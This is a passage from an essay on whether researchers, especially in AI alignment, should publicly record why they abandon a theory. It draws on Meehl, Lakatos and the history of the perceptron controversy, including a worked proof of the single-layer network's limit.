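Alignment researchers study models that companies replace every few months, whereas a biologist who takes up Herskowitz's question today can still order the same species of yeast. Someone who takes up a question about GPT-3 may find that nobody uses the model any more, and that its successors have had so much additional training that the question hardly applies to them. Turner's steering project at Google DeepMind had a promising result on one version of Gemini 1.5 and a disappointing one on the next.

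Researchers have a fairly innocent reason to drop a claim without correcting it when people have lost interest in the model it describes. A statement about how GPT-3 responds to prompts can be true but no longer matter, and retracting it would be misleading. Nearly half of the survey respondents who had kept their doubts private thought disclosure was unnecessary because the finding had attracted little attention, and much the same reasoning applies to a claim about a forgotten model.

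Changes in AI models are a good reason to drop a claim only if the claim was about particular systems. Shard theory is about how reinforcement shapes values in brains and networks generally, so it should apply to this year's models as well as to those of 2022. If its proponents lost interest because the models had changed, they should explain why the theory did not carry over. New systems can also make an old idea workable by removing the obstacle that stopped it, as happened with neural networks.

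### Is fading a fault?

Meehl clearly saw a problem with theories fading away, because the next generation inherits neither a tested result nor a known failure, and knowledge does not accumulate. Rohrer and colleagues add that the people who did the work know things about it that outsiders can recover only with great effort, if at all. An outsider may have to reconstruct the method, obtain the data and repeat the study to learn what one of the original researchers could have explained in a page.

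Lakatos's view points the other way. If a weakened research programme can recover, a public burial may come too early. The best-known example in AI is the perceptron, a simple neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, with two inputs, it multiplies each input by a weight and answers "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold *t*:

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *t*

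Suppose the network has to output "yes" only when one input is 1 and the other is 0. It must output "yes" for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both weights must be greater than *t*. It must output "no" for (0, 0), so *t* can't be negative. But then the two weights add up to more than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the network also outputs "yes" for (1, 1), which is wrong and can't be fixed by training.

Adding another layer does. One unit can detect that at least one input is 1, another can detect that both are, and a final unit can turn on when the first is on and the second is off.

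In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits of this general kind for harder tasks, such as telling whether a shape is connected. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, examined how people interpreted the proofs. The official interpretation was that neural networks could make no further progress and that researchers had to abandon them. He attributes this interpretation to the rise of symbolic AI, in which programmers write rules for manipulating symbols, and which by then had its own authorities and way of distributing resources. He found that the researchers themselves had considerable room for other interpretations.

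Papert (1988) admitted that he was not a neutral observer, because the standard version of this history gives him a role. He retold that version as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, a natural one with features taken from the study of the brain and an artificial one.

In Meehl's terms, the theorems were sound but an auxiliary assumption was wrong. To conclude from the limits of single-layer networks that neural networks had no future, people had to assume that networks with more layers would be no better, or that nobody would find a good way to train them. In the 1980s researchers showed that they could train such networks with backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight in every layer contributed to an error. Interest revived, and today's language models are neural networks with many layers.

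This strongly supports Lakatos's claim that a programme can recover after nearly everyone has written it off. It also shows that explicit verdicts carry a danger Meehl's complaint leaves out. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, writes that once a scientific dispute closes, the losers tend either to accept the winners' view or to continue in isolation, and that over time they find it harder to make their case sound plausible. The last supporters of a theory that merely fades may be better placed than those of a theory believed to have been disproved.

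Olazaran goes further in the thesis, arguing that the winning side's technical superiority results from the dispute's closing and so can't be its cause. That seems too strong here, because the contradiction in the inequalities above doesn't depend on who received the research money. Social pressure could more easily influence what people concluded about networks that nobody yet knew how to train.

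The revival of neural networks is less encouraging as a guide to whether researchers should persist with a stalled programme. We remember neural networks because they came back, but nobody keeps a list of the programmes that people pursued for twenty years without success. The networks that came back were also different, with more layers, a better training method and faster computers. And twenty years is longer than many alignment researchers believe they have.

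Another argument for letting theories fade is that people who leave make room for others. A history column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM describes how AI became more varied after researchers lost faith in its dominant approaches. Two general conferences had once dominated the field, but by the early 2010s there were about a dozen specialized ones, on subjects such as robots, neural networks and computer vision. The column quotes the robot builder Rodney Brooks: "Nobody talks about replicating the full gamut of human intelligence any more." But ambitions can return, as theories can, and several of the world's largest companies now openly pursue that goal.

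Meehl and Lakatos disagree less than they seem to. Lakatos objects to treating a programme as finished while it might still recover, while Meehl objects to losing what people learned from it. A founder can avoid both problems by writing down what the group tried, why it stopped and what might persuade it to start again, without claiming to know whether the theory is false. *Perceptrons* did part of this rather well, since careful readers could see which networks its theorems covered.

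Researchers who stop work on a theory they are unsure about, then, are at fault only if they leave no record. Rohrer and colleagues suggest ways to make it easier to leave one, including articles that authors can update and a label such as "voluntary withdrawal" for cases that don't involve fraud. A quarter of the silent respondents said they had nowhere suitable to publish their doubts. This is less of an obstacle for alignment researchers, because much of their literature is on forums where an author can add a note to an old post in a few minutes, as Turner did with his essay on reward.
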